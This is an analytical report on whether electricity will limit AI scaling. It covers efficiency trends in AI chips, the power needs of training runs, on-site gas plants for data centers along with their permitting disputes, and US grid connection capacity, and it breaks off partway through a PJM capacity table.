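For training in a fixed number format, 1.3 to 1.4 is the best-supported range. OpenAI's and Meta's figures both fall inside it, and both are for whole data centers.

### From compute to gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI turn a forecast of training compute into a forecast of power with a simple relation:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

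Longer runs need less power for the same number of operations, because a lab can use half the chips if it runs them twice as long. If compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold, then power grows 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold. That is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that EPRI found for the largest runs since 2018.

Run length can't keep growing that fast. Many large runs already take about 100 days, and at 26% growth a year they would take about 400 days after six years. By then, a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish a better model at the same time. EPRI therefore expects runs to get only 10 to 20% longer each year.

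EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 33 to 52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of the broad trend and the trend for leading chips, and the higher one adds one doubling over five years from the move to 8-bit training. EPRI drew thousands of combinations at random from these ranges. Power grew 2.6-fold a year in the middle case and between 2.2- and 2.9-fold in most cases.

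The resulting forecast is that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The starting point matters almost as much as the growth rates. The forecast starts from a trend line at about 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025, but around that time xAI trained Grok 3 in a data center with a capacity of 150 megawatts. Starting from 150 megawatts, the same growth rates would give 8 to 31 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI warns that nobody has shown that one company could get this much power, especially at the upper end of the range.

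In the next table, compute grows fourfold a year for four years and only the efficiency gain varies. The gigawatt figures are based on the largest run starting at 200 megawatts, which is about its size in EPRI's middle case for the beginning of 2026.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in power, run length fixed | Gigawatts, run length fixed | Gigawatts, runs 15% longer each year |
|---|---|---|---|
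| 1.3× | 90× | 18 | 10 |
| 1.4× | 67× | 13 | 8 |
| 1.6× | 39× | 8 | 4 to 5 |
| 2× | 16× | 3 | 2 |

If computation per watt doubles every year, one large campus can supply the biggest training run in 2030. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, a lab would have to spread the run over many sites, which is harder, although Google has already trained models across several metropolitan areas.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. Suppose chipmakers sell AI chips that draw 25 gigawatts in 2026, and the compute they sell grows 2.5-fold a year. The chips sold in 2030 would draw about 340 gigawatts if computation per watt grew 1.3-fold a year, 150 gigawatts at 1.6-fold and 60 gigawatts at 2-fold. Forecasters who agree about compute could therefore disagree more than fivefold about how much new power it needs.

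### How long the gains can last

Some efficiency gains can happen only once. EPRI's upper estimate includes the doubling from 8-bit training, but most frontier training already uses 8-bit numbers, so a forecast that starts in 2026 should leave that doubling out. Labs could get another doubling by moving to 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. A full doubling spread over four years would raise a 33% yearly gain to 58%, close to the 1.6-fold case in the table. But each cut in precision leaves fewer bits to remove and makes rounding errors harder to manage.

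Physical limits are further off. EPRI cites a 2023 estimate that processors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Even a 50-fold improvement would allow 30% annual gains for 15 years. Doubling every year would reach that 50-fold improvement in less than six years and would be much faster than the average between 1950 and 2000. For training, a forecaster who expects efficiency to double every year until 2030 therefore needs some explanation beyond better transistors.

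S&P Global (2026) reports that Nvidia promises ten times as much performance per watt from its Rubin chips as from Blackwell. It also reports Nvidia's more modest claim that Rubin can train some models with a quarter as many chips. Each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as a Blackwell chip, so a quarter as many would need about half the power. Doubling efficiency in the two years between the generations is an improvement of about 1.4-fold a year, which matches the existing trend.

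Even that may be optimistic. S&P Global also says that 2,000 Blackwell chips drawing 4 megawatts can replace 8,000 Hopper chips drawing 15 megawatts, a 3.75-fold efficiency gain. Meta planned for only half that gain. The two comparisons may involve different models and number formats, and Rubin benefits from a newer manufacturing process, an advantage Blackwell lacked. Still, forecasters should wait for measurements before assuming that Rubin doubles training efficiency.

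### Why inference is improving faster

The tenfold claim for Rubin is more plausible for inference, where faster memory and connections can improve performance far more than a chip's arithmetic rating suggests. Forkast reports the first results of AgentPerf, a test of how many AI agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200, from the older Hopper generation. Nvidia had advertised gains of up to 50-fold between the two generations. If Rubin fell short of its claim by the same proportion, the gain would be about fourfold, still much more than the trend in training.

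AgentPerf measures software as well as chips. Artificial Analysis, which runs it, lets companies use the shortcuts they use with real customers, such as reusing work from earlier steps of a conversation. That makes the test realistic, but it also means that part of a measured improvement may also be available on old chips.

The way an operator runs a system also changes the result. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Rubin that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804, about 61 times less. The system would also draw less power with five requests,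 but probably not 61 times less. Someone could therefore report a high number of tokens per watt by making users wait.

Inference capacity also grew faster than arithmetic across the fleet of chips in use. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) estimates that capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. The estimate uses an index that scores chips on their memory and connections as well as their arithmetic. If computation per watt rose 1.3- or 1.4-fold in the same year, inference per watt rose about 2.3- to 2.5-fold.

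Some of that jump is probably temporary, since owners were replacing servers that link eight chips with racks that link 72. Once these racks make up most of the fleet, switching to them can't raise the average much further. For now, though, a power shortage would hold back training more than inference. The two overlap, because reasoning models learn partly by writing out many answers, and that part of training benefits from faster inference too.

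### Computation per wafer

Whether efficiency changes which limit comes first depends on how designers achieve it. The chips from one year's wafers need this much power:

power = wafers × computation per wafer ÷ computation per watt

Smaller transistors, lower precision and better software all produce more computation per wafer and per watt, so they make both chips and power less scarce. They can also increase the power that each wafer's chips require. If a Rubin chip trains models four times as fast as a Blackwell chip while drawing twice the power, it produces twice as much computation per watt, but the same number of chips needs twice as much power.

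Better cooling reduces the power a data center needs, but not the number of wafers. Running chips below full power also saves power, but the same computation then takes more chips, and therefore more wafers. Meta planned to limit its GB200s to 960 watts so that it could fit 16% more chips into its data center and train about 11% faster. This makes sense for a company that can't get enough power, but not for one that can't get enough chips.

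Meta's choice therefore suggests that electricity limited it more than the supply of chips did. Ardestani and colleagues say that electricity has become the more serious bottleneck. Engineers who manage power can be expected to think so, but Meta's purchase of thousands of extra chips to make better use of a fixed amount of electricity supports their claim. The evidence covers only one company and a cluster it planned before the chip shortage of 2026. If Meta and others start running new chips at full power, that would suggest chips have become harder to get than electricity.

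### Why efficiency may not save power

EPRI's formula treats growth in compute as independent of efficiency. But greater efficiency makes computation cheaper, which can increase demand for it. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total energy use rises. Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Suppose efficiency doubles and the price of AI halves. Power use falls by 30% if customers respond by buying 40% more, but rises by 50% if they buy three times as much.

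Google says it cut the energy for a typical Gemini text prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Even if people had sent ten times as many prompts, the total energy for them would still have fallen by about 70%. Yet Google kept building data centers as fast as it could. The rebound in energy demand must come mostly from new kinds of work, such as agents that write code for hours, rather than from people asking the same questions more often.

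*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the prices of more than 3,000 models and found that the price of a given quality of AI fell by about half each year. But the price of completing a task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens per task and their token use grew faster than token prices fell.

Saving power alone would hardly change the price of computation. Based on Patel's estimate of what electricity adds to the cost of an H100, halving the chip's power use would make it only 3 or 4% cheaper to run. Lower prices would cause a large rebound only if chips also did more computation per dollar, as most new generations do.

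A company that is short of power will probably use more efficient chips to get more compute, even if prices don't fall. With 1 gigawatt and chips that are twice as efficient, it would get twice the compute and still use the whole gigawatt. Efficiency would then speed up AI without freeing any power for other customers. S&P Global expects efficiency to slow the growth of data centers' power demand, perhaps by tens of percent, but not to stop it.

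Rebound is therefore a much bigger problem for forecasts of electricity use than for forecasts of compute. Even with better chips, a utility may need a new power plant, but those chips still give a lab with a fixed power supply more compute.

### What to watch until the end of 2027

The Rubin thresholds for training correspond to yearly gains of about 1.2-fold and 1.6-fold, assuming two years between generations.

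| Observation | Latest figure | Power is more likely to limit scaling | Power is less likely to limit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's training speed per watt in a whole data center, compared with Blackwell | About 2×, from Nvidia's claims | Under 1.5× | Over 2.5× |
| Agents per megawatt on Rubin, compared with GB300 | 10× more performance per watt, by Nvidia's claim | Under 3× | Over 6× |
| Precision of frontier training | Mostly 8-bit | Labs try 4-bit training and give it up | Several labs train their largest models mostly in 4-bit |
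| IT capacity per H100-equivalent at new sites | About 810 watts at Abilene, 1,270 at New Carlisle | Over 550 watts at large Rubin sites | Under 325 watts |

The measurement in the first row is the most useful, but companies rarely publish it, and Meta published its own long after planning the cluster. Inference results will arrive sooner. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark that includes long coding tasks of the kind agents do. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent of chip vendors and reproducible. A good result would be weak evidence about training efficiency, and to judge that a forecaster should look for the cluster's total power and the time it took to train a known model.

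Figures for new sites are easier to get because Epoch AI estimates them from permits and satellite images. But they are given in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed, so a lab that switched to 4-bit training could get up to twice as much computation from a site without changing its watts per H100-equivalent. The figures also depend on whose chips a company buys. If Amazon opened several sites like New Carlisle, the average watts per H100-equivalent could rise even while Nvidia's newest chips improved on schedule.

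## On-site gas power for data centers

A large grid connection can take years, and chips earn nothing until they have electricity, so many data center developers are building gas power plants next to their servers instead of waiting. They can afford to because the power plant costs far less than the chips it runs. Getting enough generators, gas and permits is harder than paying for the plant.

### How a data center runs without the grid

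Generators are behind the meter when they are on the site's side of the electricity meter, where its wires meet the grid's. A site with such generators may still depend on the grid. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generators. If all of these fail, the data center can keep running by drawing 1,000 megawatts from the grid. If it can draw only 250, it has to shut down three-quarters of its load, and with no grid connection it has to shut down completely.

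An off-grid site also has to balance supply and demand on its own. A training run's power use swings faster than a gas generator can respond, so batteries or heavy flywheels cover the difference until the generators catch up. Liberty Energy, which supplies such plants, says its data center clients' batteries can, on average, deliver half as much power as their gas generators.

Most developers plan to use gas as bridge power. They start on their own generators, connect to the grid when they can and keep the generators as backup, as xAI did at its first Colossus data center in Memphis. Others don't expect to connect. Meta designed its Ohio campus never to join the regional grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

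### Choosing the equipment

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. This makes it the most efficient kind of gas plant, but also the slowest to build. The smaller turbines that developers buy instead are either jet engines adapted for use on the ground or simpler industrial machines. Piston engines work like car engines, though some are 14 meters long. Fuel cells produce electricity by reacting hydrogen from the gas with oxygen, without burning the gas.

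| | Combined cycle | Small turbines | Piston engines | Fuel cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unit | 400 megawatts or more | 5 to 60 megawatts | 0.5 to 20 megawatts | 0.3 megawatts |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $1,500 | $1,500 to $2,000 | $1,700 to $2,000 | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Wait for delivery | 3 to 4 years or more | 1 to 3 years | 15 to 24 months | Shorter, but output is limited |
| Installation | About 2 years | Weeks | Weeks to 10 months | Weeks |
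| Fuel energy turned into electricity | Over 60% | 33 to 40% | About 40% | 49 to 57% |
| Air pollution | Low for the power produced | Higher | Usually the highest | Very low, apart from carbon dioxide |

Most of these figures come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) or are derived from figures in it. The engine efficiency is based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate that 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 megawatts of engines. The combined-cycle price comes from the March interview with Patel and may be out of date, because generator prices have been rising.

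Developers mostly choose whatever generating equipment they can get soonest. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the research firm Cleanview, examined 59 projects and found only one that planned to use heavy-duty turbines. Near Columbus, Ohio, Meta's supplier combined 15 turbines of three models with 15 piston engines. The mix makes maintenance harder, but the supplier didn't have to wait for 30 identical machines.

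Fuel cells are easy to install and produce little of the pollution that air permits restrict. They are poor backup generators, though. Eliahou Ontiveros told Latitude Media that they take about two days to go from cold to full power, so they suit sites that expect to stay off the grid.

### Why reliability costs so much

The US grid has been available 99.93% of the time over the past decade, so a typical customer goes without power for about six hours a year. An off-grid plant can't share spare generators with other customers, and Pandey and colleagues consider this the main reason on-site power usually costs more than grid power.

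In one example, a data center needs 200 megawatts and installs 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Normally, 23 of them run at about 80% of full power. If one fails, the other 22 speed up slightly, and three more are on standby to cover repairs or emergencies. The owner has paid for 43% more capacity than the data center uses. With 400-megawatt turbines, the owner would need a second turbine as a spare.

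A plant for an OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity, or 1.64 gigawatts per gigawatt. Most of the extra capacity is for cooling on hot days, as in Musk's estimate. Spare engines add only 10 to 17%.

Data centers can save money by accepting more downtime. A data center that runs 99% of the time is down for 88 hours a year, compared with 9 hours at 99.9%. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% and have no backup generators, which cost about $1 million per megawatt. In the March interview, Patel and his interviewer used a rental price of $10 to $13 billion a year for a gigawatt of compute. At that price, the 79 hours of downtime that backup would prevent are worth $90 to $117 million a year. A gigawatt of backup costs about $1 billion, so it would take 9 to 11 years to pay for itself, longer than most chips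 stay in use.

This reasoning depends on how much each hour of compute earns. Holbrook and colleagues say a gigawatt used to sell AI services can bring in $100 billion a year. At that rate, those 79 hours would be worth about $900 million, and backup would pay for itself in little more than a year. A lab that earned that much from every gigawatt should want more backup, unless it could move its customers to another site during an outage. Outages do less harm to training, because a run can resume from its last saved state.

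### What an earlier start is worth

Patel argues that developers can pay far more than usual for power if it arrives sooner. He accepts $1,500 per kilowatt as the price of a combined-cycle plant and says developers could go as high as $3,500. For one gigawatt, the difference is

1,000,000 kilowatts × ($3,500 − $1,500) = $2 billion

A one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, and expensive generators add only 4% to that. If the site earns $10 to $13 billion a year in rent, opening two to three months sooner covers the extra cost.

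A gigawatt of servers needs about 1.6 gigawatts of on-site generators. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. The usual alternative is a grid connection, which doesn't require the developer to buy a whole power plant. The table shows how much sooner a site has to open under each assumption.

| Extra cost to recover | Amount | Paid from rental income | Paid from profit |
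|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive generators, 1 gigawatt | $2 billion | About 2 months | 6 to 7 months |
| More expensive generators, 1.64 gigawatts | $3.3 billion | 3 to 4 months | 9 to 12 months |
| The entire on-site plant | $5 billion | 5 to 6 months | 14 to 18 months |

Lost rental income is the better measure of what a delay costs if the chips have already arrived and would otherwise sit idle. If the owner could put off buying them, the delay would cost only the lost profit. The last column assumes that a third of the rent is profit, close to the margin Patel gives for an H100 rented at $2 an hour. Even 18 months is shorter than the wait for many grid connections.

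An owner whose chip starts six months late probably loses money, because older chips usually rent for less and Patel thinks compute is worth most in its first six months. The loss may be less than six months of income, though, because starting earlier doesn't add to a chip's working life, and the late chip might keep running six months longer.

The calculation leaves out fuel and operating costs. A gigawatt of steady output is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, small turbines with an efficiency of 36% would burn about $330 million of gas a year, compared with $200 million for a combined-cycle plant. The extra $130 million is only about 1% of the site's rental income.

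Maintenance is harder to estimate. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2-gigawatt plant with 500 small engines would need more than 2,000 minor services a year. Fuel cells need new stacks, the parts that produce the electricity, every five or six years. These costs make on-site power less attractive as a permanent source, but they matter less if the data center needs the plant for only two or three years.

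Holbrook and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that a lab such as Anthropic can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days. This assumes $100 billion in revenue per gigawatt, far above Anthropic's average, because much of its compute goes to training and research. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Patel put its compute at 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in March and expected 5 or 6 by December. If it had about 4 gigawatts in the third quarter, it earned roughly $17 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, revenue would cover the plant in three or four months, which is still a strong case for speed.

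### Gigawatts ordered and gigawatts running

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis asked in an article title whether the United States was heading towards more than 40 gigawatts of behind-the-meter data centers by 2028. In September it counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders for generators to power AI sites, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter.

Far less gas capacity is operating than developers have announced. Thomas found about 2 gigawatts in operation in June, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June. *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives Cleanview's latest count as 4.9 gigawatts.

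| Stage | Gigawatts of generators | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Over 115 | October 2026 | Newsroom America |
| Firm orders | 75 | September 2026 | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Permitted, but not under construction | 32 | June 2026 | Thomas |
| Under construction | 15.8 | November 2026 | Newsroom America |
| Operating | 4.9 | November 2026 | Newsroom America |

The figure of 15.8 gigawatts under construction is the least certain. In June Thomas counted only 1.1 gigawatts, and in October he said this had roughly quadrupled, which would make it about 4 gigawatts. Cleanview had rebuilt its tracker in the meantime, so the higher figure may reflect a broader definition.

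The operating figure agrees with SemiAnalysis's. At the Shackelford ratio, 4.9 gigawatts of generators can support 3 gigawatts of IT capacity, the amount Holbrook and colleagues expected to be running by the end of 2026. By the same ratio, 75 gigawatts of orders could support about 46. If the 40 gigawatts in the June title means IT capacity, nearly all the current orders would have to be running by the end of 2028, and on-site capacity would have to grow 3.7-fold a year. Doubling each year would bring it to 12 gigawatts by then.

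Goldman Sachs predicted in November 2025 that on-site plants would meet a quarter to a third of data centers' additional demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis forecasts a larger share, well over half, from 2028 onwards. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts 165 gigawatts of proposed capacity in the United States, more than Cleanview does, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that this total doesn't predict what developers will build.

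Data centers with their own power plants can still be slow to build. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview found in June that OpenAI and its partners had bet more heavily on their own power plants than any other AI company, yet their data centers were taking longer than competitors'. Their first two buildings in Abilene were ready within 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured, so the delays came with later and larger projects.

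### Generators, gas and workers

Elon Musk is right that buyers face long waits for turbines. Holbrook and colleagues report that the next open delivery slots are after 2030. But developers have found other suppliers. In less than a year, the number of manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to increase its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Utilities buy few piston engines, so data centers face less competition for them.

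Developers can also buy someone else's place in the queue for turbines. In the clearest public example, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. If a turbine costs $2,000 per kilowatt installed, a 46% premium would add less than $1 billion per gigawatt, about one month's rent for the data center.

Still, buyers can't all get their generators quickly. The 20 gigawatts ordered in one quarter is a rate of 80 gigawatts a year, while the three largest turbine makers may be able to produce about 60, much of which will go to utilities. Four Western companies make most of the blades for these turbines, and they also supply jet engine makers. A plant also needs transformers and switchgear, which data centers need for their own electrical systems.

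The United States has plenty of gas, but a site needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center for Oracle and OpenAI, was due to get gas in August 2026. When the pipeline company missed that date, it still had no approved route. It proposed a new date of February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas to arrive in April or May, but they don't expect enough for the full 2.45 gigawatts until mid-2028.

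Building a pipeline is easier in Texas, because one that stays inside the state needs approval mainly from one state agency. Some data center developers there build their own. But a site with a large permit may not have enough gas to use it. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied to run 5,230 megawatts of generators but has a contract for only enough gas to run about 750.

Workers may be harder to find than pipes. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data center projects will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the US has only about 10,200 of them. Piston engines don't need boilermakers, but installing them takes many electricians, who are also needed to build the data center. Builders can reduce on-site work by about 63% by assembling the mechanical and electrical systems in factories.

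### Whether private plants are reliable enough

Critics have called off-grid data centers "science experiments", and some of their engineering objections are serious. At Colossus 1, power demand swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to deal with the swings.

Swings in demand can also increase pollution. Modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half power. If a training run pauses and demand falls below that level, the turbines emit more carbon monoxide and more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

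Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries and fuel cells can supply only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may not be enough to trip the breaker. Project Jupiter would run entirely on fuel cells. To absorb its swings in demand, it may need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors, devices that store and release power very quickly. The largest existing supercapacitor installation is 58 megawatts.

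Holbrook and colleagues reply that on-site gas plants already power 3 gigawatts of servers. This shows that off-grid power can work, but xAI owned so much of the early capacity that it is mostly evidence about one company using turbines and a lot of batteries. It is weaker evidence about a campus with thousands of small engines. Thomas points out that nobody has run Caterpillar's piston engines at the scale developers now plan in West Virginia and Utah.

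Solar power with batteries would avoid the need for gas, but it has been tried only at small sites. Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a data center in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which is close to what Meta accepts. A gigawatt site would need far more land and storage.

### Permission to burn gas

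Orders for generators show how much developers are willing to pay for power, but they also need the government's permission to burn the gas. US regulators look at how much a plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. Above 250 tons of any regulated pollutant, a plant with small turbines needs a full federal review, with computer modeling of its effect on the air and a period for public comment. This can add years. Holbrook and colleagues give an example for a fairly clean 250-megawatt plant:

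250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides ≈ 241 US tons a year

This plant narrowly avoids the review. A one-gigawatt plant with the same technology would emit about 965 tons. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails federal standards, the limit is 25 tons, which a plant with the same technology would reach at 26 megawatts.

Some developers try to keep emissions just below the 250-ton threshold. Project Jupiter applied for two separate turbine plants. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the applicant promised to keep it to 248.9. State regulators said they couldn't enforce a cap so close to the threshold. About 7,000 people and groups sent comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

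The switch to fuel cells shows that money can help a developer get permission. At the prices in the equipment table, fuel cells for 2.45 gigawatts would cost about $2.5 to $6.1 billion more than small turbines. But the switch didn't end the dispute. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the new permit proceedings, and in September it refused to let them resume. Few other developers could make the same switch soon, because the leading fuel cell maker, Bloom Energy, expects to be able to produce only 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026.

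xAI started its generators first and dealt with permits later. It has run gas turbines in Memphis since 2024, some of them without permits. For Colossus 2 it chose a site a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border and put the power plant on the other side, in the town of Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines run there for up to a year without an air permit, as temporary equipment. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts.

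The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April, alleging that xAI installed and ran 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without the permits and pollution controls that federal law requires (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would be 20 times the federal threshold (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

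In October the judge rejected attempts by the Justice Department and then xAI to have the case dismissed. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air rules. She hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law. But if courts agree that turbines on trailers need permits as other turbines do, developers will lose the fastest way to start a large site. Even if xAI lost, the ruling would come long after the turbines had supplied much of the power it needed from them.

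Climate pledges have done less to slow developers down. BloombergNEF estimates that the planned US plants would emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 if developers built them all, 152 million more than if the data centers used the grid. Day and Chediak (2026) warn in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that the plants could put technology companies' climate goals out of reach. But those goals are voluntary, and Google, the first large technology company to promise carbon-free power around the clock, now plans 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at a Texas campus.

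Local opponents have more power to delay a project. The research group 10a Labs found in 2025 that they had held up $64 billion of US data center projects, according to Troutman (2026). An off-grid plant partly avoids two of their complaints, strain on the grid and higher electricity bills, but it brings pollution closer to its neighbors. Nebius, which is building a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey, dropped plans for 400 megawatts of engines after permit delays and switched to fuel cells.

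Developers can avoid much of this opposition by choosing where to build. Five states have 83% of the planned capacity, with Texas far ahead. Ohio approves on-site plants in 45 days without a public hearing. In June, developers already had permits for 32 gigawatts, 16 times the capacity then running. Permits therefore delay particular sites more than they limit the national total. But some of those permits belong to projects without customers or gas. A 560-megawatt project in Texas got its permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee.

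### What to watch until the end of 2027

| Observation | Starting point | Power is more likely to limit scaling | Power is less likely to limit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas capacity running | 4.9 gigawatts | Under 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 | Over 15 gigawatts |
| Firm generator orders | 75 gigawatts | Over 15 gigawatts canceled for lack of permits, gas or parts | Few cancellations, and other sites take the machines |
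| The xAI lawsuit | Going ahead | A court orders the turbines to stop | xAI keeps running them, even if it pays a fine |
| Project Jupiter | Permit proceedings halted | Still no permit | Fuel cells running |
| Resale price of turbine slots | 16% above the original price | Over 50% above | No premium, while AI demand keeps growing |
| Price of gas per million BTU | $4 assumed above | Over $12 for a year | Under $6 |

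Running capacity matters more than orders, because a developer can order generators long before it has gas or a permit. Reaching 15 gigawatts would require finishing about two-thirds of what Cleanview now lists as under construction. In June Thomas expected between 5 and 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and the total has almost reached the bottom of that range a year early. But even 15 gigawatts of generators would support only about 9 gigawatts of servers, less than half of what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, so the grid will still have to supply most AI data centers at the end of 2027.

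Canceled orders and cheap turbine slots could have several causes. Eliahou Ontiveros expects gas turbine orders to peak in 2026 because buyers who need power by 2028 can no longer get turbines in time. Turbine orders could then fall even if demand for engines and fuel cells was strong. If orders for all three fell while H100 rental prices were dropping, the more likely cause would be that AI companies needed less power.

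Expensive gas would have little direct effect on AI companies. At $12, fuel for a gigawatt of small turbines would cost about $1 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the rent under most of the prices above. But about 60% of American households use gas for heating and cooking. If they blamed data centers for higher bills, state governments might become less willing to approve new plants.

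## How fast the US grid can connect new data centers

Most US data centers still get their power from the public grid. A utility can connect a data center only if its lines and transformers can carry the extra power. The region also needs enough power plants to meet peak demand with the data center running. A shortage of grid equipment or power plants can take years to fix.

### From application to connection

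A developer who wants, say, 500 megawatts for a new campus applies to the local utility. The utility's engineers simulate the grid with the new demand added and check whether any equipment would overload, including when a line or transformer fails. If any would, they design network upgrades, such as a new substation. The developer then signs an agreement and posts financial guarantees, and the utility orders the equipment and builds.

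Much of the delay comes after the studies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common experience in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later says it can't deliver them until 2029, because the transformers, high-voltage breakers or network upgrades aren't available sooner. Some developers have committed billions of dollars by then, but the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

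New power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. The table gives typical waits, with study times from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| PJM's ordinary study of a new plant | 1 to 2 years |
| PJM's expedited study | About 10 months |
| Delivery of a power plant's main transformer | 3 to 4 years, up from about 18 months |
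| Developing a gas plant, from start to finish | At least 4 years, up from about 2 |

Halving PJM's ordinary study time would save a plant only 6 to 12 months. PJM (2025) reported that about 57 gigawatts of projects had finished their studies and could start construction. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that since 2020, 24 gigawatts of projects with signed connection agreements have failed before producing any power, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas. Permits caused 29% of the changes to project schedules, and supply chains caused 23%.

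### How much a power plant counts

Grid planners count only the part of a power plant's rated output that they can rely on when supply is tight, called its accredited capacity. A gas plant loses some credit because it can break down, often in the same cold spell as other gas plants.

Planners discount solar farms much more, because PJM is most likely to run short in winter, when there is less daylight. Suppose it might run short in ten hours of the year, and eight of them are dark. If a 1,000-megawatt solar farm produces 500 megawatts in each of the other two, its average over the ten hours is 100 megawatts, so planners would credit it with about 10% of its rating. Another solar farm would add even less, because it would help in the same two hours. In some congested parts of Texas, planners give new solar farms almost no credit.

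A battery's credit depends on how long shortages last. A 100-megawatt battery that can run for four hours delivers full power throughout a four-hour shortage, but averages only 50 megawatts over an eight-hour one. Once a region has enough batteries to cover brief shortages, most of the remaining risk comes from long ones, so each new four-hour battery receives less credit.

Accredited capacity can also change without anyone building anything. PJM's demand response program pays some customers to cut their electricity use when supply is tight. When PJM required these customers to be available all year, their rating rose from 69% to 92%. Their accredited capacity grew by 1,768 megawatts in the next auction, mostly because of the higher rating.

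Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US developers to add more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, but less than 10 gigawatts of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. They expect accredited capacity to grow by a net of only about 15 gigawatts a year, rising above 20 by the end of the decade. They also expect data centers to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 in 2030. That year, new accredited capacity would cover only about a quarter of data centers' new demand, even if no one else needed any of it.

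This is why they expect grid headroom (accredited capacity minus peak demand and required reserves) to fall below zero by 2027. Headroom varies by region, which the national total doesn't show. They also acknowledge that utilities often don't know their own headroom and that clever developers can find room that others missed.

### PJM's 6.5-gigawatt shortfall

PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year and sets the price by auction. In December 2025, it bought capacity for the year starting in June 2027. The headroom calculation below uses figures from that auction and from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The peak demand and accreditation rate are calculated from PJM's published requirement.

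| Step | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164.6 |
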